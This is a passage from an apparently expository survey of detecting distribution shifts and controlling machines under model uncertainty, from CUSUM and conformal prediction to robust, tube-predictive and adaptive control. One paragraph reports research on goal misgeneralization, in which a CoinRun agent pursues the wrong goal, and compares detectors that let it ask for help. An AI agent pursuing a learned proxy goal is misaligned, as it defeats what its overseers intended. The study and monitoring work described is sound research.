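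No test can avoid the tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that the CUSUM test has the shortest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become very rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by the same criterion. Better measurements can shorten the delay. Doubling the size of the shift relative to the noise cuts it to a quarter.

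Faster sampling also shortens the detection delay if the noise in each sample is independent. At 100 samples a second, the delay would fall to about 0.23 seconds for a detector that raises one false alarm every 17 minutes. But consecutive camera frames share most of their noise, so extra frames add less information than this calculation assumes. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips and kinds of weather, whereas a car on a single trip may encounter only one kind of weather, so its inputs are correlated even in normal conditions. A CUSUM test designed for independent inputs will therefore raise more false alarms than intended.

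The test also requires p₁, a description of the world after the change, which engineers cannot write for a change that nobody foresaw. They can instead run several tests for different kinds of change at once, or apply CUSUM to a general score of unfamiliarity, but the test is then no longer optimal for the change that occurs.

### Tracking the error rate

A system that makes forecasts can also monitor how often they are wrong. Conformal prediction gives a forecaster a known error rate. An engineer collects the errors from 999 past forecasts, such as forecasts of where another car will be in half a second, and takes the 900th smallest error as a margin. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it has a 10 percent chance of exceeding the margin.

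After a change in conditions, the old margin is wrong. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method replaces the fixed target error rate α with a working value α_t, which sets the margin at each step, and updates it by

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the last forecast missed by more than the margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.001, which narrows the margin. These movements cancel when one forecast in ten misses.

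The method makes no assumption about how the data change. Over T steps, the actual share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ T).

With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 91/T. It guarantees that the error rate will be within one percentage point of its target after 9,100 forecasts, or about 15 minutes at 10 forecasts a second. For the 19 measurements available in the running example, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate, so all the misses could fall within the same few dangerous seconds.

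The working value, α_t, can still serve as an alarm. If a sudden change makes every forecast miss, α_t falls from 0.1 to below zero in 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds. The margin is then infinite, and the planner can no longer rule out any position for the other car. With a step size of 0.1, two misses in a row are enough to push α_t below zero, but in normal operation this would happen by chance about every ten seconds. The method also requires prompt feedback on whether each forecast was right. A car can check a forecast of its neighbour's position half a second later by measuring where the neighbour is, but it may never get confirmation of whether a shape at the roadside was a pedestrian.

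### Whether the change affects the task

A large change in the inputs can be harmless. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should monitor whether the whole system is about to fail at its task, instead of whether one model's input is unusual. In their example, a delivery drone might fail to recognize an unfamiliar species of bird. If the bird is far away, the error hardly matters, but missing a nearby tree could cause a crash. A drone may also survive one missed detection but not several in a row. Sinha and colleagues want monitors that track how a model's uncertainty affects the planner and the system's actions, and that also draw on sensors the model does not use. They considered building such monitors a largely open problem, because most existing scores evaluate a model in isolation.

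*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to detect prediction failures in driverless cars. A car's planner assigns a cost to each possible course, given the predicted movements of other road users. The detector calculates the cost of the chosen course under the movements that actually occurred, and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 99 percent of the costs under the predicted movements. A pedestrian who steps half a metre towards the car's path therefore triggers an alarm despite the small prediction error, but a cyclist who unexpectedly turns away from the car does not, even though the error is large. The threshold needs no calibration data because, if the predictions were correct, the actual cost would exceed it one percent of the time.

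*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two warning signs, a run of unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty about which action to take. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one network to match the outputs of a second, fixed network on normal inputs. The gap between their outputs grows when an input is unlike those used in training, so a larger gap indicates a less familiar observation.

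A system can also fail when almost everything looks familiar. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a test based on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past walls, gaps and enemies to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to a random place, the agent ran past it to the end wall, as skilfully as before. Reaching the coin and reaching the wall had been rewarded equally during training, so training could not teach the agent which was the goal.

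Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used this game to test whether an agent can recognize such a situation and ask for help. Plaut, a co-author, describes the experiment in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. By the end of training, the agent collected the coin about 95 percent of the time. At each step in the altered levels, it could follow its learned policy or ask for help, and once it asked, an expert played the rest of the level. The researchers compared detectors based on output confidence, ensemble disagreement and two versions of SVDD, one applied to the image and one to the network's internal features. They varied each detector's threshold and plotted the average score against how often the agent asked for help. The baseline agent decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

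Ensemble disagreement and SVDD did no better than random requests. Output confidence did better, as did a rule that ignored the agent's observations and asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut suggests that the sophisticated methods failed because moving a small yellow coin is a subtler change than their designers had in mind. The fixed-probability rule worked because an agent that has run past the coin spends longer in the level and so has more chances to ask. Plaut notes that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If reaching the wall did damage, a late request would not help.

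Average scores in the experiment varied only from roughly 8 to 10 points, probably because an agent running to the wall often hits the coin on the way. Even the best methods had only moderate success. Still, the experiment clearly shows that detectors of unfamiliar inputs can miss the one change that matters to the task.

### What can be learned without examples

A detector usually learns from normal data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this can work in principle. The learner sees only samples from the normal distribution and must then classify a mixture of normal and abnormal inputs. The paper defines detection as learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as the number of samples grows, for every pair of distributions in a given class.

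Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable over the class of all pairs of normal and abnormal input distributions, because the two can overlap. If a worn sensor and a healthy one sometimes give the same reading, that reading alone can't identify the fault. Even without overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Detection becomes learnable in some restricted cases, such as images whose content and style differ clearly from the training images. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

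*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of samples depend on the distribution being learned. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between normal and OOD data does not guarantee that OOD detection is learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of samples is consistent with infinitely many distributions of normal data, and these differ in which points between the samples count as normal.

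Detection becomes learnable under the relaxed definition if the designer knows that normal and abnormal inputs always lie more than some distance τ apart. The detector can then accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training sample. It never accepts an abnormal input, and it rejects fewer normal ones as the samples cover more of the space. If the normal inputs also lie within a bounded region, a fixed number of samples is enough for any distribution in the class. That number can be enormous. If each measurement's range is divided into 10 intervals, there are 10 cells to cover for one measurement and a million for six. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtained positive results when one of the two distributions has a suitably smooth density, and they suggest that practical methods succeed because real data have similar helpful properties. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances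 Transformer* (2024) extends the analysis to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

CoinRun violates the separation assumption in practice. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels in an image of the whole screen, so the altered level lies very close to a normal one. A τ small enough to catch it would also reject many ordinary levels.

### Failure detectors for robot foundation models

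Since 2025, researchers have tested detectors on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of robot movements. *SAFE* reports that these models succeed on 80 to 90 percent of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 percent of new ones. The models often meet new tasks and complete some of them, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would stop them too often.

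*SAFE* instead trains a small network on the robot model's internal features to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. In one simulated run, the features moved into a region typical of failures when the robot dropped a pot. *SAFE* compares detection methods by the area under the ROC curve, the percentage chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On new simulated tasks, the better version of *SAFE* averaged 78, and the best method based on distance in feature space averaged 74. Output confidence reached at most 62, the reverse of its ranking in CoinRun.

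These figures do not measure whether the alarm comes in time, because a detector can score well by recognizing a failure that has already happened, such as the pot being on the floor. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted only alarms raised at or before the moment of failure. They compared nine detectors, including their own, which they trained on the part of each failed run before the failure. Their score averages the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A detector that flagged runs at random from the first step would score 20.

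| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new skill | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |
| *SAFE* (recurrent version) | 62.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

In simulation, simple distance is the best of the three detectors on familiar tasks, but it falls below chance on a new skill. On a new task with a real robot, even the best detector is only slightly better than chance. Performance therefore drops most in unfamiliar situations, where a detector is most needed. The real-robot tests covered only eight tasks, and an AI model labelled the moments of failure from video, so small differences between detectors mean little.

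Promised false-alarm rates also fail to hold when conditions change. Conformal prediction, a common way to set the alarm threshold, limits false alarms on runs like those used for calibration. In simulation, Podolinsky and colleagues found that standard conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target on new tasks in at most 21 percent of trials. Their method adds a target for timely detection and gives no threshold if the calibration data cannot support both targets. It gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, depending on the target. In the others, it met its false-alarm target on new tasks 40 to 86 percent of the time.

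The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common failures are. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of failures and flags 10 percent of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, 89 percent of its alarms are correct, but if one run in a hundred fails, only 7 percent are. An operator would soon learn to ignore alarms that are so often wrong.

Computation is no longer the obstacle, since Podolinsky and colleagues' detector adds 0.12 milliseconds to each decision. But the robot model in their simulations produced a new set of movements only every 400 milliseconds. At that rate, the detector would get four readings in the 1.96 seconds of the running example.

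Other groups have combined different signals. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. This combination did well on nearly all the real-world tasks, while each score alone did well on only some. *Tri-Info* (2026) reports that its detector transferred to new conditions, where none of the earlier detectors it tested worked consistently.

### Detectors in a safety case

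Regulators and engineers often judge a system by its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed how detectors can support such an argument. They conclude that detection techniques are useful throughout development as well as in operation, with caveats that safety engineers need to consider.

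The review distinguishes between problems that can trigger the same alarm. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the design conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because its engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The safety case no longer applies when the car meets the Chinese sign, while the other two problems mean the safety case was wrong about what the car could do. Ordinary faults can also look like changes in the world, such as when a software module designed for temperatures in Celsius receives one in Fahrenheit.

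Hodge and colleagues therefore treat the detector as a check on the safety case. The detector should record any evidence that the safety case's assumptions no longer hold. Engineers should decide before deployment what the system will do immediately after an alarm and how they will correct the cause.

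## Controllers built for the worst case

A system that waits for an alarm loses part of the time it has to act to detection delay. Robust control avoids this delay by using one fixed rule, which the designer chooses in advance to work for every model in a stated ambiguity set, the set of models the designer regards as possible. Guo describes this set as usually a ball centred on the designer's best guess, called the nominal model, with a reliable limit on that model's error as the radius. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, excludes controllers that change while running, because they belong to adaptive control.

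### A game against every model in the set

Robust control can be treated as a game. The designer picks a rule, and an imagined opponent who knows the rule then picks the model and the disturbances that do the most damage. A small example is

x_next = a x + u + w.

The controller measures x exactly and can apply any correction u. It knows that a lies within Δ of a nominal value a₀ and that the disturbance w is never larger than W. Suppose it applies u = −k x. The part of the deviation that survives the correction is (a − k) x, and the opponent can make the size of a − k as large as |a₀ − k| + Δ. The best gain is therefore k = a₀, which gives

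|x_next| ≤ Δ |x| + W.

If the deviation starts at zero, its bound is W after one step, W + ΔW after two, and W + ΔW + Δ²W after three. When Δ is below 1, the bound never exceeds W/(1 − Δ), which is 2W for Δ = 0.5 and 10W for Δ = 0.9. When Δ is 1 or more, no limit is guaranteed, because a steady disturbance can push x further out at every step.

A cleverer rule would not help against an opponent who can change a at every step. Once the controller has chosen u, the possible next positions fill an interval that extends Δ|x| + W to either side of its centre, so at least one end is at least that far from zero. But if the law of motion is unknown but does not change, Xie and Guo's learning rule works for slopes up to about 2.91, whereas a fixed linear gain works only for slopes below 1. The fixed gain has the advantage that its bound holds from the first step.

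### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

Interest in robust control grew after engineers found that optimal controllers could be fragile. A standard method of the 1970s, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, combines a filter that estimates the system's state from noisy measurements with a gain that minimizes the average squared deviations and corrections. If the controller can measure the whole state exactly, it needs no filter and is guaranteed to stay stable even if the actuators have only half their expected effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no stability margin is guaranteed once the filter is included.

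Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one control and one measurement. Let m be the actual effect of the control divided by the effect the designer assumed. The system is unstable if

m > 1 + 1/(d f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here q is the weight the designer puts on deviations, and σ is the assumed strength of the random disturbances. With q = σ = 1, an actuator about 6 percent stronger than expected makes the system unstable. With σ at a trillion, an error of one part in four million does the same. Raising σ removes almost all of the margin in this example, though engineers often raised it because they believed it made a design less sensitive to errors. The filter predicts the effect of each correction using the assumed value of m, so an error in m also corrupts the estimate of the state.

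Bernharsson and Åström point out in *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane* that a wrong model can make a system unstable, whereas disturbances cannot. Treating model error as one more random disturbance therefore does not solve the problem. In the example above, *w* adds a limited amount to the deviation at each step, but an error in *a* multiplies the deviation.

### The small-gain condition

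Engineers test a design against model error by splitting the feedback loop into a known part, the nominal system and its controller, and an unknown part, the error. The gain of each part is the largest factor by which it can amplify a steady oscillation of any frequency. If the product of the two gains is less than 1, a signal weakens each time it goes round the loop and dies out.

NASA's lecture *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) proves that this condition is exact when the designer knows only that the error is stable and has a gain below some limit e. The loop is stable for every such error if and only if the gain of the known part is at most 1/e. If the gain is higher, the known part amplifies too much at some frequency. The proof constructs an error that returns the signal at that frequency in step and at full strength, so the oscillation never dies out. Engineers can put this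 error into a detailed simulation to see how it would affect the real machine. In the example with a and Δ, the known part is a one-step delay with a gain of 1, so the condition again requires an error below 1.

The lecture applies the small-gain test to a system whose model is accurate to 10 percent for slow movements but may be off by 100 percent at about 20 radians per second (three cycles per second). A controller that responds up to 6 radians per second passes, and would still pass if the errors were three times as large. A faster controller, which responds up to 30 radians per second, fails, and an error of 70 percent of the permitted size makes it oscillate indefinitely. It would be considered safe by the older measure of phase margin, the extra lag a loop can tolerate, because it has 76 degrees and military aircraft typically need 45.

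The small-gain test can also be too strict, because it allows for errors that cannot occur. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* gives an example in which two errors enter a system at different points. The test also allows for interactions between them, so a design can fail it even when no possible pair of errors would cause instability. Lehtomaki showed that tests that use an error's known structure can guarantee stability against larger errors than tests that use only its size.

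### What H-infinity design minimizes

The largest gain over all frequencies is called the H-infinity norm. The goal of H-infinity design is to find the controller that minimizes the worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance energy, as *Competitive Control* (2021) explains. The energy is the sum of the squared disturbances, and the cost is usually a weighted sum of squared deviations and corrections. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applies the idea to four-rotor drones and formulates the problem as a zero-sum game in which a controller tries to minimize the cost and an adversary tries to maximize it.

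For the system x_next = 2x + u + w, with a cost of x² + u² at each step, the controller with the lowest average cost differs from the H-infinity controller.

| Controller | Average cost, random disturbances of variance 1 | Worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy |
|---|---|---|
| Best on average, u = −1.62x | 4.24 | 9.47 |
| H-infinity, u = −2x | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The controller with the lowest average cost saves effort by leaving 38 percent of each deviation for the next step. This works well when disturbances are random and tend to cancel, but the effects of a steady push build up. The H-infinity controller removes the whole deviation in one step, so a steady push adds no more cost per unit of energy than any other disturbance. Its average cost is 18 percent higher, but it almost halves the worst-case cost. It also remains stable for growth factors up to 3, compared with 2.62 for the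 other controller.

### Planning inside a tube

These designs do not account for limits on where a machine may go and how much force it can apply, but model predictive control does. At every step, the controller plans a sequence of corrections over a fixed horizon, applies the first one, and plans again from the new position.

Uncertainty makes planning much harder. *Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković, 2016) compares a planner that fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance with a careless man crossing a street. The opposite extreme is to plan a response to every possible series of disturbances. Even if each disturbance could take only its two extreme values, a 20-step plan would have to cover more than a million series.

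Suppose the machine in the running example replans ten times a second. At each step, its deviation grows by a factor of 1.22, full correction moves the machine 11 centimetres, and gusts shift it by up to 1 centimetre. If the planner commits to a fixed sequence of corrections, the machine may be 8 centimetres from its planned position after 5 steps, 29 after 10 and 56 after 13. The machine must stay within 50 centimetres of the line, so a planner that looks 13 steps ahead finds no feasible plan, even when the machine starts exactly on the line.

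Tube model predictive control solves this by including feedback in the forecast. The planner chooses a path for the nominal model, and a fixed feedback rule pulls the real machine back towards that path. Engineers calculate in advance how far the machine can stray under this rule, which defines a tube around the path. *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (2021) explains that the whole tube has to satisfy the limits, so the planner tightens every limit by the size of the tube.

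If the feedback in the running example cancels each deviation in one step, the tube extends only 1 centimetre on either side of the path, however long the horizon. The planned path must then stay within 49 centimetres of the line, and the planner must reserve 11 percent of the available correction for the feedback.

The tube is wider when feedback corrects errors more slowly. For a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses a tube whose size at each step is 0.815 times the previous size plus a constant. Over the 20-step horizon, the tube grows to 5.3 times its initial size, close to its limit of 5.4. With a factor of 1 or more, it would grow without limit, and a long enough horizon would again leave no feasible plan.

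An error in the model widens the tube further, and the effect increases with distance from the line. Suppose the machine has to hold a course 10 centimetres off the line to avoid an obstacle, and its growth factor may differ from 1.22 by up to Δ. The tube then extends (1 + 10Δ)/(1 − Δ) centimetres on either side of the course.

| Possible error in the growth factor, Δ | Tube, either side of the course | Share of full correction needed in the worst case |
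|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 cm | 31% |
| 0.2 | 3.8 cm | 61% |
| 0.3 | 5.7 cm | 83% |
| 0.4 | 8.3 cm | 112% |

With an error of up to 0.4, the planner has to reject this course because the machine might need more correction than it can apply. The machine could still follow the line itself, where the tube extends only 1.7 centimetres. Allowing for a larger error therefore reduces what the machine can do, even if that error never occurs.

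### The price of instability

Gunter Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, drew attention to a limit that applies to every design method. In the printed version, Stein (2003) complained that modern design software hides this limit from its users. The limit concerns sensitivity, S(ω), the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω. A value below 1 means that feedback helps, and a value above 1 means that it makes matters worse. Hendrik Bode's integral fixes the total over all frequencies:

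∫ ln S(ω) dω = π × (sum of the unstable growth rates).

For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so a controller that reduces errors at some frequencies must increase them at others. For an unstable system the total is positive, so the increases outweigh the reductions. In the running example, where the growth rate is 2, the total is 2π. Stein called this conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

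In theory, a designer could spread the dirt thinly over an unlimited range of high frequencies. Stein replied that real hardware behaves as its model predicts only up to some frequency, the available bandwidth Ω, so all the dirt has to fit below it. For a system with growth rate p that needs good performance up to a frequency of about Ω₁, the lowest possible peak in sensitivity is approximately

exp[(π p + Ω₁)/Ω].

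A high peak also means a small safety margin, because the smallest change in the loop's response that can make it unstable has a size of 1 divided by the peak. Stein applied the formula to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds its growth rate was 6 per second, about that of a one-foot stick balanced on a hand. With Ω = 40 and Ω₁ = 3 radians per second, the peak is at least 1.7. The best phase margin Stein could obtain was about 35 degrees, but the military standard required 45. Several teams had spent years looking for a controller that met the standard, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the standard. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, or at least 20 radians per second in the running example.

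Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this analysis against detailed models of the X-29. The bandwidth of 40 was about right, but Stein had attributed it to the bending of the fuselage and the speed of the computers. Grauer traced it mainly to the actuators and the control law, so the available bandwidth depends partly on the controller as well as the hardware. For the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, a bandwidth estimated from the hardware gave overly optimistic results, though direct calculations still showed that the aircraft's margins were adequate. Grauer concluded that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits. The integral itself held in Grauer's numerical checks.

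### What the set leaves out

A worst-case guarantee covers only the models in the set. Suppose a controller applies u = −2x to a system whose deviation x doubles at each step without control, and a fault reverses the actuator. The correction that should have cancelled the deviation now adds to it, so the deviation quadruples at each step. Adding the reversed actuator to the set would not help, because no fixed linear gain stabilizes the system with both the normal and the reversed actuator.

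Mathematics can't determine whether a set is large enough. Lehtomaki argued that this depends on the physics of the machine and on the assumptions behind its model. Engineers rarely write those assumptions down, and Lehtomaki observed that "there is no 'truth in modelling' law in systems theory". Making the set very large doesn't solve the problem either. Lehtomaki noted that the most robust controller for a stable system is no controller at all, but such a system may respond too slowly or let disturbances through.

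Defenders of robust control can reply that the alternatives also depend on assumptions, and that a fixed controller works from the start, before a system has had time to detect or learn anything. Raković warns that an ordinary predictive controller that is stable for its model can lose stability under disturbances, so designers should build in robustness rather than assume it. Designers can also make the controller less conservative by describing the possible errors more precisely.

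Another way to make the controller less conservative is to estimate the set of possible values for the unknown parameters from data. *Self-Tuning Tube-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) updates this set as the system runs and rebuilds the tube from it. In the running example, one step from a known position x determines the growth factor to within W/|x|. With gusts of up to 1 centimetre, a step that starts 10 centimetres from the line determines it to within 0.1, but a step that starts 1 centimetre away determines it only to within 1, which is almost useless. A machine that stays close to its line therefore gets little information about its dynamics. The self-tuning method adds small random test signals to the corrections to get better data, and it has to widen the tube to make room for them.

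A set estimated from past data can also become wrong if conditions change suddenly. If the set has already shrunk, the new growth factor may lie outside it, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The system may not detect this until a measurement is inconsistent with every value in the set.

In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026) adjust the safety margin around obstacles. An adaptive controller makes the machine follow a known reference model, and part of the margin shrinks as the machine follows the model more closely. They tested the method on a simulated drone flying around a sphere. The safety guarantee still requires the designer to know in advance how wrong the controller's parameters could be.

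## Controllers that adjust themselves during operation

A fixed controller has to suit every model in its set, whereas an adaptive controller changes its own parameters according to what it observes while running. Guo considers it plausible that adaptive controllers can handle larger uncertainties than fixed ones, because they use information that the designer did not have. In a lecture, the control theorist Hovakimyan traces the idea to the early 1950s, when engineers designing autopilots for a wide range of speeds and altitudes found that no fixed gain suited all of them.

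### A gain that rises until it is high enough

Suppose that nobody knows the growth rate in the running example. The machine applies u = −k x and raises its gain k whenever it is off the line:

dk/dt = γ x².

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the true growth rate is 2, the deviation follows dx/dt = (2 − k) x, so it grows while k is below 2 and shrinks once k is above 2.

To prove that such a rule works, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can never increase and that limits how far the system can go. One that works here is

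V = x²/2 + (k − 3)²/(2γ).

The rate of change of V is (2 − k) x² + (k − 3) x², which equals −x² because the terms containing k cancel. V therefore never rises, so neither x nor k can grow without limit, and V keeps falling until x has died away. The number 3 is used only in the proof, not in the controller. For any other constant growth rate, the same proof works with 3 replaced by a number larger than that rate.

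The proof promises that the machine will return to the line, but not that it will stay within half a metre on the way. Dividing one equation of motion by the other gives the exact path. If k starts at zero,

x² = x₀² + (4k − k²)/γ,

which is largest when k reaches 2. The peak deviation is √(x₀² + 4/γ). Starting 1 centimetre from the line, and ignoring the limit on u, the machine peaks at 63 centimetres for γ = 10 and at 6.4 centimetres for γ = 1000. The slower version is lost, since the recoverable region ends at 50 centimetres. It crosses that limit after 2.06 seconds, only a tenth of a second later than a machine that makes no correction, because x² is tiny at first and the gain hardly moves. The peak stays below half a metre if γ is above about 16. Above about 27, the correction also stays within the available 1 metre per second.

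In both cases the gain k ends at about 4, twice the growth rate. Adaptation stops when the deviation reaches zero, whether or not the gain has reached a correct value.

Engineers usually adapt many parameters at once and make the machine imitate a reference model, a simulated system with the desired behaviour. Autenrieb and colleagues prove that such a controller is stable using a Lyapunov function of the same form, with one part for the tracking error and one for the errors in the parameters. The tracking error goes to zero from any starting point, but the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. They also point out that stability alone does not keep a machine within its safety limits while it is still adapting.

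Their proof and the proof for k both assume that every actuator pushes in its expected direction. If a fault reverses the correction, a rising gain strengthens the push in the wrong direction. With γ = 1000, the machine reaches half a metre in 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.96 seconds with no controller.

### Why faster adaptation is not free

These results suggest making γ as large as possible. Real sensors and actuators rule that out.

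Sensor noise makes the gain k drift upward. The controller squares its measurement, and a square is never negative, so noise raises the gain even when the machine is exactly on its line. Suppose the noise has a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1 centimetre and changes too fast for the machine to follow. The gain then rises by 0.0001 γ per second, which is 0.1 per second for γ = 1000.

A high gain would do no harm if corrections acted instantly, but suppose each one takes effect 0.1 seconds late. If the gain is high enough, the machine crosses the line before the correction for its old position takes effect, and that correction pushes it further out on the other side. At the stability limit, the machine oscillates steadily at a frequency ω that satisfies ω = 2 tan(0.1 ω), or about 14.3 radians per second, and the gain is √(4 + ω²), or about 14.5. The machine is stable only for gains between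 2 and 14.5, and the drift raises k towards the upper limit.

| Adaptation speed γ | Peak deviation, without noise or delay | Time for noise to raise k from 4 to 14.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 cm | 2.9 hours |
| 27 | 38 cm | 65 minutes |
| 100 | 20 cm | 17 minutes |
| 1000 | 6.4 cm | under 2 minutes |

Once the gain passes the stability limit, the oscillation grows, and the larger deviations raise the gain even faster. The adjustment rule has no way to lower it again. An operator would see the machine work normally for an hour and then oscillate off its path within seconds.

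In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed that the adaptive laws of the time could become unstable when the model left out fast modes of the real system. In their best-known example, the designer assumes that the system has a single slow mode. The real system has two more, both fast and well damped, which most engineers would leave out of a model. The ideal feedback gain is 1, and the real system remains stable up to a gain of about 17, so a fixed controller would have ample room for error. The adaptive controller raises its gain past 17 when the command contains an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency the three modes together delay the response by half a cycle, so feedback that should oppose the motion reinforces it. Even under a constant command, a small persistent disturbance could make the gain drift until the system became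 unstable.

The stability proofs were correct, but they assumed that the model had the right structure and that only its parameters were unknown. Rohrs and his co-authors concluded that the algorithms were unfit for practical use, because every physical system has some fast dynamics that its model omits.

### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Control theorists responded with several changes to the adaptive law. One of them, the dead zone, switches adaptation off while the measured deviation is small enough to be noise. With γ = 1000 and a dead zone of 3 centimetres, the machine in the running example drifts from 1 to 3 centimetres before it starts adapting, and it peaks at a deviation of 7 centimetres instead of 6.4. But noise that stays below 3 centimetres can no longer move the gain once the machine is back on its line. To set the size of the dead zone, the designer has to know how large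 the noise can be.

Leakage pulls the gain back towards zero all the time:

dk/dt = γ x² − σ k.

This method needs no bound on the noise, but the controller slowly loses what it has learned. When the machine is on its line, k decays until it falls below 2, and the deviation starts to grow again. With γ = 1000 and σ = 0.1, the machine strays from the line repeatedly, by less each time, and settles 1.4 centimetres away, where the deviation is just large enough to offset the decay in k.

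Projection confines the parameters to a range that the designer has chosen. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (Satharasi, Ogri et al., 2026) uses a version that cancels only the part of an update that would move the estimates out of the range. In the running example, an upper limit of 10 on k would keep the machine below the unstable gain of 14.5 regardless of noise. But choosing the limit requires bounds on both the growth rate and the delay, and a designer who has both could fix k at 8 instead of adapting it. Adaptation is worthwhile only if no fixed gain works well over the whole range of conditions.

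### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control, which Hovakimyan developed with Chengyu Cao in the 2000s, can update its estimates as fast as the computer allows, but uses a low-pass filter to remove rapid changes before they reach the actuators. It is named after the measure of gain in its stability condition, which is a small-gain condition like those of robust control. Hovakimyan describes the method as separating adaptation from robustness, because faster adaptation no longer reduces the tolerance to delay.

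Critics asked what the adaptation then contributes, and the running example shows why. Let d stand for everything unknown in the machine's motion, so that dx/dt = u + d, and suppose that the designer wants dx/dt = −m x. The controller estimates d, passes the estimate through a filter that removes frequencies above about ω, and subtracts the result. If adaptation is so fast that the estimate equals d, the correction works out as

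u = −(m + ω) x − m ω ∫ x dt.

This is a proportional-integral controller, a type commonly used in industry. All its gains are fixed, and it does not include the growth rate. In the running example, m + ω must exceed 2 for stability, and a delay of 0.1 seconds requires it to stay well below 14.5, so the designer faces the same choice as with a fixed gain.

In 2014, Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley used a result of this kind to argue that L1 control of a linear system converges to such a controller and performs no better. Other critics, including Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and Kumpati Narendra, regarded L1 as a standard adaptive controller with an added filter and saw no advantage over the established repairs. Supporters point to its guaranteed bounds on behaviour during adaptation, which many older designs lack, and to successful flight tests. Those tests show that L1 controllers work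 on real aircraft, but a well-chosen fixed controller might have passed them too.

### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that made 199 research flights between 1959 and 1968. On high flights, it coasted into air so thin that its tail surfaces had almost no effect. Minutes later it fell back into dense air, where a small movement of the same surfaces had a large effect, so a controller gain suited to one condition was badly wrong for the other.

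One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which set its own gains. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller compared the aircraft's rotation with that of an ideal aircraft and multiplied the difference by the gain. The ideal aircraft responded to a pitch command with a time constant of half a second. A device called the gain changer raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. This was meant to keep the gain on the verge of instability without measuring speed or air density.

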